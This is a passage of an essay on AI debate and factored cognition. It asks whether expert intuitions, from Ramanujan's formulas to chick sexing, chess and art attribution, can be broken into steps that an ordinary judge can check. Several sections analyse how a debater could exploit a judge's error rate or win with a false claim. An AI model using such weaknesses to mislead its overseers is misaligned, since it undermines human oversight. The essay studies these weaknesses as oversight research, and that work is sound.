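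Ten identities in the lost notebook, known as the mock theta conjectures, were also hard to prove. Andrews and Frank Garvan showed that they fall into two groups of five, and that if one identity in a group is true, so are the other four. That left two to prove, and Dean Hickerson proved them in 1988, 68 years after Ramanujan's death.

### Were there really flashes of insight?

Many biographers have written that the goddess Namagiri gave Ramanujan his formulas in dreams. Berndt says nobody can prove or disprove this, but he agrees with Hardy that Ramanujan basically thought like most other mathematicians. Berndt told the journalist Hema Vijay that he thinks each theorem "was worked out, and not devised in a flash".

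The house-number story is weak evidence for a mysterious gift. The puzzle reduces to the Pell equation in a few lines of algebra. Mathematicians have used continued fractions to solve such equations since the eighteenth century, and continued fractions were one of Ramanujan's favourite subjects. An experienced number theorist could probably make both connections within a minute. So Shah's example breaks down into about three steps, even if Ramanujan took them too quickly to notice.

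In another famous story, Hardy visited Ramanujan in hospital and said that his taxi had the dull number 1729. Ramanujan replied that it was the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways (1<sup>3</sup> + 12<sup>3</sup> and 9<sup>3</sup> + 10<sup>3</sup>). But he had written this in a notebook before he came to Cambridge, so he may simply have remembered it.

Wolfram thinks Ramanujan did a huge number of calculations and used the results to guess what was true in general. Littlewood similarly said that Ramanujan looked no further once a mixture of evidence and intuition had made him certain. Ramanujan was pleased when Hardy told him that some of his results were already known, because this confirmed that they were right. That suggests he didn't regard his intuition as infallible.

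However, explaining the house number doesn't explain the modular equations. Berndt believes that Ramanujan worked those out too, but he can't say how, so his belief rests on his general impression of Ramanujan. Even if Ramanujan did work everything out, he may not have done it in steps he could have described, let alone steps small enough to hand out to strangers. The sceptics have shown that the best-known stories are exaggerated, but not that a tree of ordinary people could have produced the notebooks.

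The reply doesn't need the people who check a result to think like the person who found it. Watson, Berndt, Deligne and Hickerson confirmed Ramanujan's claims without thinking as he did, and in Berndt's case without finding out how he had thought. But they had to make discoveries of their own, because Ramanujan left no proofs of these claims. Suppose two debaters had argued in 1916 over whether his conjecture about τ(*p*) was true. A sound argument for it was possible in principle, but the debater defending it would have had to invent about half a century of mathematics before the judge had anything to check.

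## Does checking a single step already need intuition?

Once somebody has found a proof, the judge still has to decide whether each step follows from the ones before it. A deeper objection to the reply is that she does this by intuition. Alice can explain a doubtful step by breaking it into smaller ones, and those into smaller ones still, but at some point the judge just has to see that a step is right. Splitting up an argument would then only move the need for intuition to the smallest steps.

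### Achilles and the Tortoise

The classic version of this worry is a short comic dialogue from 1895 by Lewis Carroll, who wrote on logic as well as on Wonderland. Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, takes a small piece of reasoning from Euclid:

- **A:** Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- **B:** Two sides of this triangle are both equal to the same thing.
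- **Z:** Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept that Z follows. Achilles therefore asks him to accept C, which is that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but points out that he still needs a reason to accept Z. Achilles offers D, which is that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then has to offer E for the same reason. When the narrator comes back some months later, they have reached step 1,001, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

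The Tortoise grants every new statement Achilles puts to him but never draws the conclusion. The usual lesson is that a rule of inference is something you apply to premises, not another premise, so adding premises can't replace applying the rule. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in their introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, note that nobody published a response in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now treat the dialogue as a classic.

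Debate trees contain Carroll's C, since every explanation of a statement *s* includes the claim that the other statements jointly imply *s*. But a judge who accepts every statement in the explanation, including that claim, still has to conclude *s* for herself.

A computer program can avoid the Tortoise's regress. Suppose a program adds Q whenever its list contains P and "if P, then Q". It doesn't need the rule as a further line on the list, because it is built to follow it. Proof assistants such as Lean work this way. So Carroll's regress shows only that somebody or something has to follow a rule without first consulting another rule, not that every inference takes insight. A person might do that just as mechanically as a program, but we also want the judge to notice when a step follows a bad rule.

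### Seeing that it follows

René Descartes thought that people know each step of a deduction by intuition. In his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, which he left unfinished around 1628, he used "intuition" to mean a clear and attentive mind's grasp of something too plain to doubt. He compared a long deduction to a chain. You can know the last link is connected to the first without seeing the whole chain at once, as long as you have looked at every link and remember that each one holds the next.

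Chudnoff defends a modern version of this view in *The Rational Roles of Intuition* (2014). He imagines Smith, who has no mathematical training and knows that a cone and a cylinder have the same base and height. If Smith concludes that the cylinder has the greater volume, he is justified. If he concludes that it has exactly three times the volume, he is right but not justified. Chudnoff thinks this is because Smith can see that the first conclusion follows but can't see that the second does. To be justified, Smith must also draw the conclusion partly because he sees that it follows.

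The philosopher Paul Boghossian used Carroll's regress to argue against this kind of view. Suppose you know that if today is the 20th, a certain pianist is playing at Carnegie Hall, and that today is the 20th. You conclude that she is playing. If you may draw that conclusion only because you see that it follows, then you seem to reason that the inference is valid, that anyone who knows this and the premises may draw the conclusion, and that you may therefore draw it. But that reasoning is another inference, which would need its own insight.

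Chudnoff replies that this treats the intuition as an extra premise. He thinks it works partly like a command. In an example he takes from Elizabeth Anscombe, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical, but one directs the shopper and the other describes what he did. On Chudnoff's view, an intuition that some premises support a conclusion both describes that support and directs you to draw the conclusion, which you do without adding another premise.

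Boghossian has since become much more sympathetic to intuition. In 2000 he complained that the word seemed to be a name for the mystery rather than a solution to it (quoted in Bengson 2015, *The Intellectual Given*). By 2018 he was using intuition to explain how people take their premises to support a conclusion. In *Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, Boghossian (2020) argues that nobody can explain a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't rest on observation) without appealing to intuitions at some point.

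Boghossian had hoped that understanding a claim would be enough, and he still thinks it sometimes is. You can work out that a quadrilateral has four interior angles from its definition as four line segments joined end to end. Being disposed to accept the simplest logical steps may even be part of understanding them. If someone agreed that Mary ate the apple and the pear but denied that she ate the apple, and could offer no theory to explain the denial, Boghossian would doubt that they meant what we mean by "and". A judge who behaved like the Tortoise would raise a similar doubt about "if".

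But other claims simply strike people as true. You may be sure that it would be wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, without being able to say why. Boghossian thinks you have an "intellectual seeming", which presents something as true much as eyesight does, but without a visual image. He also argues that such moral judgements can't come only from understanding the words. If he is right, definitions won't always be enough for a judge to see that a step is correct.

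Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, objects that people often infer things without representing the premises as supporting the conclusion. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" has worked out who is there, but she probably has no concept of one thing supporting another. That seems right, so inference in general may not need the kind of intuition Chudnoff describes. But the objection does little to show that a debate judge can do without it, because judging a debate is what Tyler Burge calls critical reasoning, in which people explicitly consider whether some premises support a conclusion. Smithies distinguishes this from everyday inference.

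### Cognitive primitives

Harth came to the same problem from factored cognition. He observed that debate and HCH both contain a step that, by definition, nobody decomposes and that happens entirely inside one person's head. In a debate, this step is judging the final statement. In HCH, it is what Hannah does with her question once she has the replies from her copies.

He thought people were wrong to picture intuition as a special kind of thinking. When you catch a ball, your brain does something like physics without letting you watch. When you read "5 × 8", the answer just appears. Yet nobody says that these things take intuition. Or suppose a conjecture strikes you as true, and two minutes later you find a short proof. The proof can't be why you believed the conjecture in the first place, but from then on you will mention the proof and not your intuition. Harth concluded that calling something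 intuition doesn't tell us how a person reached a result. It is just what we say about results that we can't explain afterwards. (He thought catching a ball is an exception only because it doesn't seem impressive enough to need explaining.)

This makes Ramanujan less mysterious but makes the objection more general. If Harth is right, we all see the results of our thinking and not the process, as Ramanujan did. A cognitive primitive is a task that a given mind does in one go, with no access to the steps inside it. Different people have different primitives. A programmer may know that 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, while someone else starts at 2 and keeps doubling. At 512 she may have to add 500 and 500, then 12 and 12, then add the results. Ramanujan's primitives gave him answers most people couldn't find in a month.

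Harth's account of the word "intuition" needs a small correction. Ramanujan sometimes had an invalid explanation for a correct formula. Harth's test implies that he had no need to appeal to intuition in those cases, because he could give an explanation. It would be better to say that we appeal to intuition when we can't give a valid explanation.

Factored cognition can either give people new primitives or use the ones they already have. Harth doubted that it could add many of the valuable ones, which, like a grandmaster's sense of a chess position, are hard to acquire in an hour. A scheme can start with an expert in Hannah's place, but it can't add much to the expert's primitives. This is a serious limit for HCH, where the primitives have to be good enough to find the answer. In a debate they only have to be good enough to judge the last step, and Alice can keep splitting her argument until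 she reaches steps that this particular judge can check.

### Which intuitions does the judge need?

A defender of the reply can therefore admit that the judge relies on intuition at every step, as long as many other people share those intuitions and somebody can test them. Ramanujan's intuitions were a problem because almost nobody shared them and testing them could take decades.

Bengson's example of a sophisticated intuition is Ramanujan seeing what is special about the taxi number 1729. He may only have been remembering it, but suppose he did see it. Hardly anyone else could, but anybody can check that no smaller number is the sum of two cubes in two ways, by writing out the 66 sums of two cubes between 1<sup>3</sup> and 11<sup>3</sup> and seeing that no total below 1729 appears twice. (Larger cubes aren't needed, because 12<sup>3</sup> + 1 is already 1729.) Each addition relies on primitives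 too, but millions of people share them, and a calculator can confirm the results.

Some steps are easier to get wrong. Suppose Alice wants to prove that if *n*<sup>2</sup> is divisible by 3, then so is *n*. She says that *n* × *n* is a multiple of 3, so *n* must be a multiple of 3. This may look fine to the judge. Bob asks the judge to try the same step with 4 in place of 3. The square of 6 is 36, which is divisible by 4, but 6 isn't. Alice's conclusion is true, but her step is incomplete because it needs the fact that 3 is prime. This one example is enough to correct the judge's intuition. You can also test the judge by giving her a hundred steps that you already know to be right or wrong and counting her mistakes.

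Small checks can also catch errors that experts miss. Chudnoff offers √7 + √10 > √3 + √17 as a truth that most of us can know only by calculation or by being told. It is false, since the left side is about 5.81 and the right side about 5.86. If you square both sides and simplify three times, the claim becomes 4,489 > 7,344. The error is probably a slip and doesn't affect his argument, but finding it takes only arithmetic and the ability to see which of two whole numbers is bigger.

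The judge's intuitions can also improve during a debate. *In Search of Intuition* (Chudnoff 2019) describes cases in which an expert guides a novice to an intuition the novice wouldn't otherwise have had. A good diagram might give the judge such an intuition about the cone and the cylinder. A clever guide could also lead the judge to "see" something false, so it matters that Bob can reply.

### How people judge proofs

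All this assumes that ordinary judges are fairly good at telling valid steps from invalid ones. Experiments suggest that many people aren't, at least without training. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber 2008) summarises several of these experiments. In one, Annie and John Selden gave eight undergraduates four arguments for the claim about *n*<sup>2</sup> and 3. Only one argument was valid, and the students' initial judgements were at chance level. In another, thirteen mathematics majors read a flawed proof in real analysis. Six rejected it, but only two of them for a good mathematical reason.

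Weber then gave the Seldens' four arguments to eight mathematics professors, none of whom specialised in number theory, and asked them to think aloud as they judged each one. He told them students had written the arguments. The professors took five to twenty minutes to judge all four, and six finished in under ten. Weber reports the results as an illustration of how mathematicians can successfully judge such arguments.

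He also had four harder arguments, presented as possible submissions to an expository journal. Three were valid, and the fourth was an invalid foil he wrote himself. With 45 minutes for this part, five of the professors had time for only two arguments, and only two professors got through all four.

The professors sometimes checked a doubtful step by writing out a rigorous proof, but they also reasoned informally and tried examples, as Bob did with 36. Their judgments also depended on their knowledge of the concepts and on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written the argument. Weber also describes earlier work with Lara Alcock on the general principle used to get from one line of a proof to the next. Authors often leave this principle out, so the reader has to supply it, in effect writing Carroll's C herself, and then decide whether it is true. Most students in their research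 didn't do this.

So the intuitions the judge needs may be common only among people with a lot of practice. The reply still holds, since there are far more trained mathematicians than mathematicians like Ramanujan. The Seldens' students also improved during their interviews, because the questions made them reflect on what they had read. A debate should include the same kind of question for the judge.

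Disagreement among trained people is more worrying. Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians whether a purported proof in undergraduate calculus was valid, and they disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it, and those who rejected it were more confident. The researchers then showed those who had accepted it a reason other mathematicians had given for rejecting it, and most didn't change their minds.

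It isn't clear that the mathematicians in that last result were mistaken. If they were, the result would look bad for debate, which depends on judges changing their minds when Bob points out a real mistake. But Inglis and colleagues conclude that mathematicians don't share a single standard of validity. Two people can agree on what a proof leaves out and disagree about whether the author was entitled to leave it out. In a debate, the judge can ask Alice to fill the gap. The disagreement no longer matters if she can, and the judge still learns something if she can't.

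Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, showed five arguments to 94 mathematicians and also found disagreement, over a visual argument and one that relied on a computer. The mathematicians regarded both as atypical and knew that many of their colleagues might judge them differently. This is somewhat reassuring, because a judge who knows that a step is controversial can ask for a different one.

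### Two hundred steps

Even a good judge makes mistakes, and long arguments give her many opportunities. Suppose a proof has 200 steps, and each has a 1 per cent chance of containing an error that the checker doesn't notice. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one unnoticed error is

1 − 0.99<sup>200</sup> ≈ 0.87.

To get this down to 5 per cent, the chance for each step would have to be about 1 in 3,900.

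If a second checker independently caught 99 out of every 100 errors that the first one missed, the chance of any error getting through would fall from 87 to about 2 per cent. But people with the same training tend to miss the same things. Inglis and colleagues' results suggest that if one applied mathematician forgives a gap, another is more likely to forgive it too. A second checker with a different background would probably be more useful than another expert from the same department.

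Debate has the same problem even though the judge rules on only one step, because Bob chooses which one. Suppose Alice has a valid proof of 200 steps, and the judge has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting any given step. By the same arithmetic, there is an 87 per cent chance that the judge would reject at least one of them. If Bob knows the judge well enough to find such a step, he can win against a correct proof.

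Alice can answer by splitting that step into smaller ones, where the judge should be harder to fool. The organisers can also put the disputed step to several judges. So we most need to know how often the judge is wrong about the steps that a clever opponent would pick, even after Alice has explained them. A test that uses randomly chosen steps would measure her average error rate instead.

### Passing every step

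People can also check every step correctly and still pass a bad argument. Suppose one person confirms that P follows from Q, and another confirms that Q follows from P. Both are right, but if the argument gives no other support for P or Q, it is circular, and neither person has seen enough of it to notice.

Words and symbols can also change their meaning between steps. Ramanujan, for example, used Σ1/*x* for more than one quantity. If one checker passes a step because it is true of one of these quantities, and another passes the next step because it is true of a different one, the conclusion may be false of both. Factored cognition makes this mistake more likely because each person sees only one task and will naturally choose the interpretation that makes sense of it.

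Someone who sees the whole argument can sometimes tell that it is wrong before finding the bad step. Alice's argument about *n*<sup>2</sup> uses only facts about 3 that are also true of 4, so it can't be a complete proof of something that is true of 3 and false of 4. In Harth's exercise about R<sup>7</sup>, you could ask where the proof uses the fact that 7 is odd. But someone given only claim 3 to check wouldn't think to ask that.

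Descartes' remedy was to go through the chain repeatedly until he could pass from the first link to the last so quickly that he hardly needed his memory and seemed to grasp the whole at once. That might work for seven claims, but nobody could do it with the 17 million lines of Lean that prove the Riemann Hypothesis.

A program can check whether an argument is circular by tracing which steps depend on which, and a shared list of definitions can keep words from changing their meaning. If the argument is not circular, its words keep their meanings, and every step is valid, then the conclusion follows from the starting assumptions even if nobody understands why. Some philosophers want more from a proof. Weber mentions Thomas Tymoczko, who held that a mathematician must also be able to understand it. That is reasonable if you hope to learn from a proof or adapt it to another problem, but a judge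 who only has to decide whether a claim is true doesn't need to understand the proof.

### Saying what was meant

Before anyone can check a formal proof of a claim, somebody has to translate the claim into formal language, and no rule of inference guarantees that the translation is right. Take Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. You might write it like this:

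*For every even number n above 2, there are whole numbers p and q such that, if p and q are prime, then p + q = n.*

This is trivial to prove, though it looks plausible. Let *p* and *q* both be 4. Since 4 isn't prime, the "if" part is false, which in logic makes the whole "if … then" statement true. A computer would correctly accept this proof immediately. The mistake is in the statement, which should say that *p* and *q* are prime and that *p* + *q* = *n*.

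A proof assistant can follow rules of inference without anyone's intuition, but a person still has to recognise that the formal statement means what she had in mind. This is why the people who checked the Riemann Hypothesis proof compared its theorem with a statement that specialists had already vetted.

A person can test this judgement too. If she tried to prove the faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture for odd numbers, she would find that the same proof works, even though 11 isn't the sum of two primes. Two people could also write the statement separately and have a computer check whether their versions are equivalent. These tests may miss a mistake that both people made, and someone still has to know which results to expect. But a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof, so people can examine it far more carefully, though they also have to examine the definitions it uses.

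This works well when people agree about what they mean. Boghossian points out that if you define a quadrilateral as a figure with four sides, it makes no sense to ask whether that is the correct concept of a quadrilateral. But if you define "wrong" so that it covers ignoring someone's pain when you could easily relieve it, people can always ask whether your definition picks out the acts that really are wrong. He thinks the same is true of normative concepts in general, including those we use to say which beliefs are justified. A debate about whether an act is wrong could therefore depend on how the question is worded, even if every later step is valid. To judge the wording, people may have to rely on cases that simply strike them as right or wrong, with no steps to check.

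## Which expert judgements have no step-by-step justification to check?

Like someone making a moral judgement, a chick sexer, a chess master or an art historian may give a confident verdict and have little to say about how they reached it. But the three experts' verdicts differ in how well someone else could check them. The chick sexer has reasons that she has never put into words. The chess master's verdict has a complete justification, but it's far too long for anyone to go through. The art historian's impression may itself be most of the evidence, and the same goes for many judgements about what is plausible or right.

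### Chick sexing

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females as early as possible, because males lay no eggs and cost money to feed. A professional chick sexer can do this on the day the chicks hatch. She squeezes open the vent under the tail and looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98 per cent accuracy. Many of them can't explain how they tell the sexes apart. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) quotes one who said, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

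Biederman had tried on and off for almost twenty years to find the difference between male and female chicks in a published set of pictures. Then he and Shiffrar visited Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the part of each picture that mattered. Once they knew where to look, they saw that the bump was rounded in males and flat or pointed in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of this, he agreed.

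They wrote a page of instructions and tested it with 18 pictures, nine of each sex. Students and academics who knew nothing about chick sexing first sorted the pictures by intuition. Half of them then spent about a minute reading the instructions, and everyone sorted the pictures again in a new order. Those who had read the instructions improved from 60.5 to 84 per cent correct, while the others fell from 59 to 54 per cent. Five professionals with an average of 24 years' full-time experience got 72 per cent.

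A minute of training had not made the novices better chick sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from a study of rare and difficult types, and the professionals were used to live birds, which they can squeeze to see how the bump changes shape. All five professionals got the same female wrong, probably because the camera angle made a hollow bump look rounded. The professionals said their best accuracy on the job was about 99.4 per cent. Biederman and Shiffrar thought the novices were highly unlikely to match that straight away, partly because opening the vent takes manual skill.

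However, the instructions did change which pictures the novices got wrong. The correlation between their scores on individual pictures and the professionals' scores rose from 0.21 to 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match. This doesn't prove that the professionals use the same cue, since a misleading picture could fool people who use different ones. But the reply to the Ramanujan objection doesn't depend on which cue the professionals use. To decide that a particular chick is male, a judge needs to know that its bump is round and that round bumps nearly always belong to males. Seeing the bump's shape takes ordinary eyesight, and anyone can test the rule by cutting chicks open and looking at their sex organs, which is how hatcheries settled disagreements between sexers.

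In the 1960s, one hatchery paid chick sexers one cent for each chick they sexed correctly and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone who was right less than about 97 per cent of the time would have owed money.

The rule about round bumps doesn't cover every bird. The professionals needed about two and a half months to reach 95 per cent accuracy, then years to learn the rare types, where the bump isn't clearly one shape or the other. Biederman and Shiffrar think sexers probably match these birds to examples they remember. They suggest that trainees could learn faster from an album of rare types. A judge could use the same album to compare a disputed chick with labelled pictures.

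A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to find the cue before a judge can use it, just as somebody had to find the proofs of Ramanujan's formulas. People had kept poultry for thousands of years before someone in Japan worked out, in the 1920s, how to sex day-old chicks.

### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. You can recognise a friend's face among a million others, but you usually can't say how. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge. Polanyi thought something stayed tacit even when a witness put together a likeness from a police collection of noses, mouths and other features, because she couldn't say how she matched a nose in the collection to the one she remembered.

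Polanyi was probably right about the witness. But "can't tell" may mean that the person who knows something can't explain it, or that nobody can. Polanyi's examples support the first claim, while the objection to factored cognition depends on the second. Carlson had apparently never described the bumps as round or flat, yet two psychologists were able to do so after watching him work.

Horsey thinks experts like these generally rely on separate cues, even when they seem to take in the whole thing at once. In 1940 Britain urgently needed people who could identify aircraft. Some enthusiasts were very good at it but had no idea how they had learned, so the new training centres had to find out by trial and error how to teach it. Soldiers now learn partly by attending to particular cues. Biederman and Shiffrar give a rule for sorting drawings of seven Cold War tanks. If the back of the turret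 is completely curved, the tank belongs to the Warsaw Pact. This rule lets you sort the drawings in a second, which you probably couldn't have done before reading it.

Horsey's main evidence comes from reading. When experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", which sounds like "rose", they often said yes. They must have turned the letters into sounds without noticing, though most people feel that they recognise whole words at a glance. This is good evidence that people can be wrong about how they recognise things, but weaker evidence that someone could list the cues behind every kind of recognition, because written words, unlike faces, consist of a small set of standard parts.

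Experienced bird-watchers identify distant birds by their overall look, which they call "jizz", but they generally want something more objective to confirm the identification. Horsey tells a story about a wading bird whose jizz nobody recognised. A large crowd gathered before it landed close enough to see properly, and it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail.

### Does explaining a judgement make it worse?

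Polanyi also thought that attending to details can spoil a skill. A pianist who concentrates on her fingers may be unable to play. If expert judgement works like that, asking experts for their reasons could damage their judgement.

In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published an experiment that seemed to show this. People watched a short video of a staged bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others listed American states and their capitals. Those who had described him were later 25 percentage points less likely than the others to pick him out of a line-up of eight photographs. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

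Alogna, Attaya and colleagues repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories for their *Registered Replication Report* (2014). Because of a mistake in the plan, people wrote their descriptions straight after the video and then spent 20 minutes on a crossword before seeing the line-up. The effect was only about 4 points. When 22 of the laboratories moved the crossword first, so that people described the robber just before the line-up, the effect was about 16 points and went in the same direction in every laboratory.

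But the robber was in every line-up, so nobody could tell whether describing him had harmed people's memory or just made them reluctant to pick anyone. In *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes therefore added line-ups without him. Describing him right away made no significant difference, but describing him after 20 minutes made people worse at telling him from innocent men, possibly because the later descriptions contained fewer details that set him apart.

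Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues (2022), in *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, tried the delayed version with a new video, 2,000 people and six-face line-ups.

| Witnesses | Picked the culprit, when present | Estimated chance of picking an innocent suspect, when the culprit was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–30, no description | 60.4% | 5.6% |
| Aged 18–30, description | 44.0% | 3.1% |
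| Aged 60 or over, no description | 36.8% | 6.1% |
| Aged 60 or over, description | 20.0% | 3.6% |

Describing the culprit reduced both kinds of pick. If half of all line-ups contain the culprit, these figures imply that a suspect picked by someone in the younger group is guilty about 92 per cent of the time without a description and 93 per cent with one. For the older group, the figures are 86 and 85 per cent. Holdstock and colleagues found no significant loss in people's ability to tell guilty from innocent, and concluded that describing the culprit had made them more cautious. Nobody has explained why this differs from the earlier result, and *When words paint the picture* (Kleider-Offutt and Meacham, 2026) still gives both explanations.

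Giving reasons can also change people's preferences. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) asked 49 students to judge strawberry jams. (This is Timothy Wilson, not the Wilson of the line-up experiments.) Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert ratings than those who didn't, and a study of 243 students' preferences for college courses gave a similar result. But these students weren't experts, and agreeing with experts is a debatable test of whether you have picked the right jam. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that changing your mind after thinking about reasons isn't harmful in itself, and that your new opinion may be better informed.

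All these experiments are about people explaining their own judgements, but a debate doesn't require the expert to explain hers. She can give her verdict first, and the debaters can look for reasons afterwards, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with Carlson. If a judge has to recognise something herself, the debaters should show her the thing itself, not a description of it. Extra caution would also do little harm in a debate, where wrongly accepting a claim is usually worse than wrongly rejecting one.

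HCH is more exposed to the problem because Hannah and her copies have to put into words everything they pass on. In 1993 Schooler and two colleagues reported that thinking aloud made people worse at puzzles that require sudden insight but had little effect on puzzles that people solve by logical steps. If that holds for harder problems, writing everything down may interfere more with finding an answer than with checking one.

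### A winning position in chess

A chess master may glance at a position and say that White is winning. If she means that White can force a win, and she is right, a complete justification exists. Chess has fixed rules and no element of chance, so with perfect play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw.

Suppose the claim is that White can force checkmate within 20 half-moves, ten by each side. White needs only one good move each time but has to be ready for every reply. With about 35 legal replies each time, the number of lines to check is

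35<sup>10</sup> ≈ 2.8 × 10<sup>15</sup>.

This work is easy to divide because each line is a separate small task. If everyone on Earth checked one line a second without sleeping, they would finish in about four days. But many wins take longer than ten moves. For 20 moves (40 half-moves), there are 35<sup>20</sup> lines, or about 7.6 × 10<sup>30</sup>, and the same people would need about 30 trillion years.

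Some wins have much shorter proofs. If White gives check on every move and Black never has more than two legal replies, there are at most 1,024 lines in ten moves. Different orders of moves also often lead to the same position, so a checker could skip many repeated positions. But most positions that a master calls winning don't have a proof short enough for people to check.

A debate needs only one line of play. Alice plays White and Bob plays Black, and a judge who knows the rules can see whether Alice gives checkmate in time. If both play perfectly, the result settles the claim. The same advantage lets a debate judge decide problems in PSPACE.

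But the debaters may not be good enough. Suppose the master is wrong, but Black can escape only by finding the one saving move five separate times. If Bob has a 95 per cent chance of finding each move, he finds all five only about 77 per cent of the time, and Alice wins the other 23 per cent of debates with a false claim. The judge can ask different debaters to play the position again, and a single successful defence would at least show her where to look for White's mistake.

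Masters often mean something less definite. "I prefer White" is a claim about how games between imperfect players tend to go. A proof about perfect play wouldn't settle it, because Black might be likely to lose a position that perfect play would draw. Strong players could test the claim by playing the position out a hundred times, and the judge could count the results.

This works because chess players agree on which moves are legal and who has won. When a general says a plan of attack will succeed, she is also making a claim about every way the enemy might respond. Two debaters could play that out as a war game, but they would first have to agree on what each side can do and what would result, and the general's intuition may be mostly about those things. If the debaters disagree about them, neither can show the judge the answer by making another move.

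### Attributing a painting

An art historian may be sure that a painting is by Vermeer before she has any argument for it. Some of her impression may come from cues she could learn to state. In the 1870s Giovanni Morelli proposed attributing Italian paintings by comparing details such as ears and fingernails, which he thought artists painted out of habit. A judge can make these comparisons as well as anyone. But a painter's pupils may pick up the same habits, and once someone publishes a list of cues, forgers can imitate them.

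Laboratory tests are usually better at ruling out an attribution than at establishing one. If the paint contains a pigment that nobody made before 1900, Vermeer didn't use it. But if all the pigments are from the seventeenth century, the painting could be by any of his contemporaries, so the historian's impression may still be a large part of the case for Vermeer.

A defender of the reply can suggest testing the historian on 50 unfamiliar pictures whose authorship is certain from documents she hasn't seen. If she gets 47 right, the judge has some reason to trust her verdict, even though the judge can't see what she sees. The debate is then partly about the historian's record, which people can check one picture at a time.

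The test pictures have to resemble the disputed one in relevant ways. A historian could have an excellent record with pictures that weren't meant to deceive and still do badly with a forgery made to appeal to historians. In 1937 Abraham Bredius, a leading authority on Dutch art, declared a newly discovered *Supper at Emmaus* a masterpiece by Vermeer. Han van Meegeren, who had forged it, confessed in 1945 and painted another picture under supervision to prove he was capable of the forgery.

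### Plausible conjectures and promising research

Mathematicians often judge that a conjecture is plausible long before anyone can prove it, and scientists judge that a line of research is promising. These judgements have no finished argument to divide into steps, but there are usually some reasons for them. For example, Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes is unproved, but computers have confirmed it for every even number up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. Larger even numbers also tend to be the sum of two primes in more ways. There are two ways for 10, six for 100 and 28 for 1,000.

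A judge can check each of these facts, but she also has to decide how much they support the conjecture. Counting the cases where it holds isn't enough. The logarithmic integral, a well-known approximation for the number of primes below *x*, has been too high in every case anyone has computed, but Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is sometimes too low.

*What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, in the MIT Press Reader, quotes a letter from Benjamin Franklin to Joseph Priestley describing a way of splitting up hard decisions. Franklin divided a sheet of paper into two columns, added reasons for and against over three or four days, and then worked out where the balance lay. Different people could easily fill in different parts of the columns, but working out the balance is harder to share.

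Suppose two mathematicians start with even odds on a conjecture and agree on five independent considerations, four in favour and one against. The first thinks these multiply the odds by 3, 2, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, which gives 9 to 1, or a probability of 90 per cent. The second thinks they multiply the odds by 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4, which gives about 2.2 to 1, or 68 per cent. They disagree only about how much each consideration should change the odds, and neither may be able to explain where her numbers came from.

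To find out whose numbers are better, we could have both mathematicians give probabilities for a hundred open conjectures, and then see how many of those each rated at 90 per cent turn out to be true. This can take a long time. Mathematicians needed 58 years to prove Ramanujan's conjecture about τ(*p*), for example. The conjectures that people settle quickly may also differ from the rest. Whole fields can be wrong together, as most experts may have been about the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

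Research directions are even harder to test. If everyone thinks a direction is hopeless, nobody tries it, and nobody finds out whether they were right. But a hunch that a direction is worth a month's work doesn't need much justification if that month will show whether the hunch was right. The lack of justification matters more when someone has to rely on the hunch before the results come in, for instance when they can fund only one of two expensive projects.

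### Basic moral judgements

Suppose Alice claims that it would be wrong to read a friend's diary aloud at a party for a laugh. Bob asks why, and she says it would humiliate the friend. Bob asks what is wrong with that. Alice may have another answer or two, but eventually she has to rely on the judge finding something plainly bad. A judge who checks a proof also has to see that each step follows, so relying on the judge in this way isn't an objection by itself.

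The debaters can still help a lot. They can check facts, such as whether the friend would mind, and they can compare cases. If the judge thinks it wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others, but acceptable to divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one person, Bob can ask what the difference is. She may suggest that we mustn't use people as a means to an end, and Bob can then test her principle on a third case. Philosophers use the term "reflective equilibrium" for the end point of this process, when someone's principles and judgements about cases fit together.

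But moral judgements can't be checked against a later result, the way cutting open the chick checks a judgement of its sex. Two people can each make their moral views consistent and still disagree, with no way to find out later who was right. Widespread agreement is also less reassuring here. Aristotle defended slavery, and a judge who relied on what most free men in Athens found obvious might well have agreed with him. A debate could have exposed part of the mistake, because Aristotle claimed that some people can't reason well enough to run their own lives, and Bob could have asked for evidence of that. It would have done less to change the mind of a judge who simply felt that slaves didn't matter.

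This may not be a problem for factored cognition in particular. The objection from genius was that experts can settle questions that small tasks can't. If the only support for a moral judgement is that it strikes people as right, then a judge who shares that intuition has as much support as any expert. The objection works only if some people have better moral intuitions than the judge and she can't find out who they are.

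## When does it matter how a claim was found?

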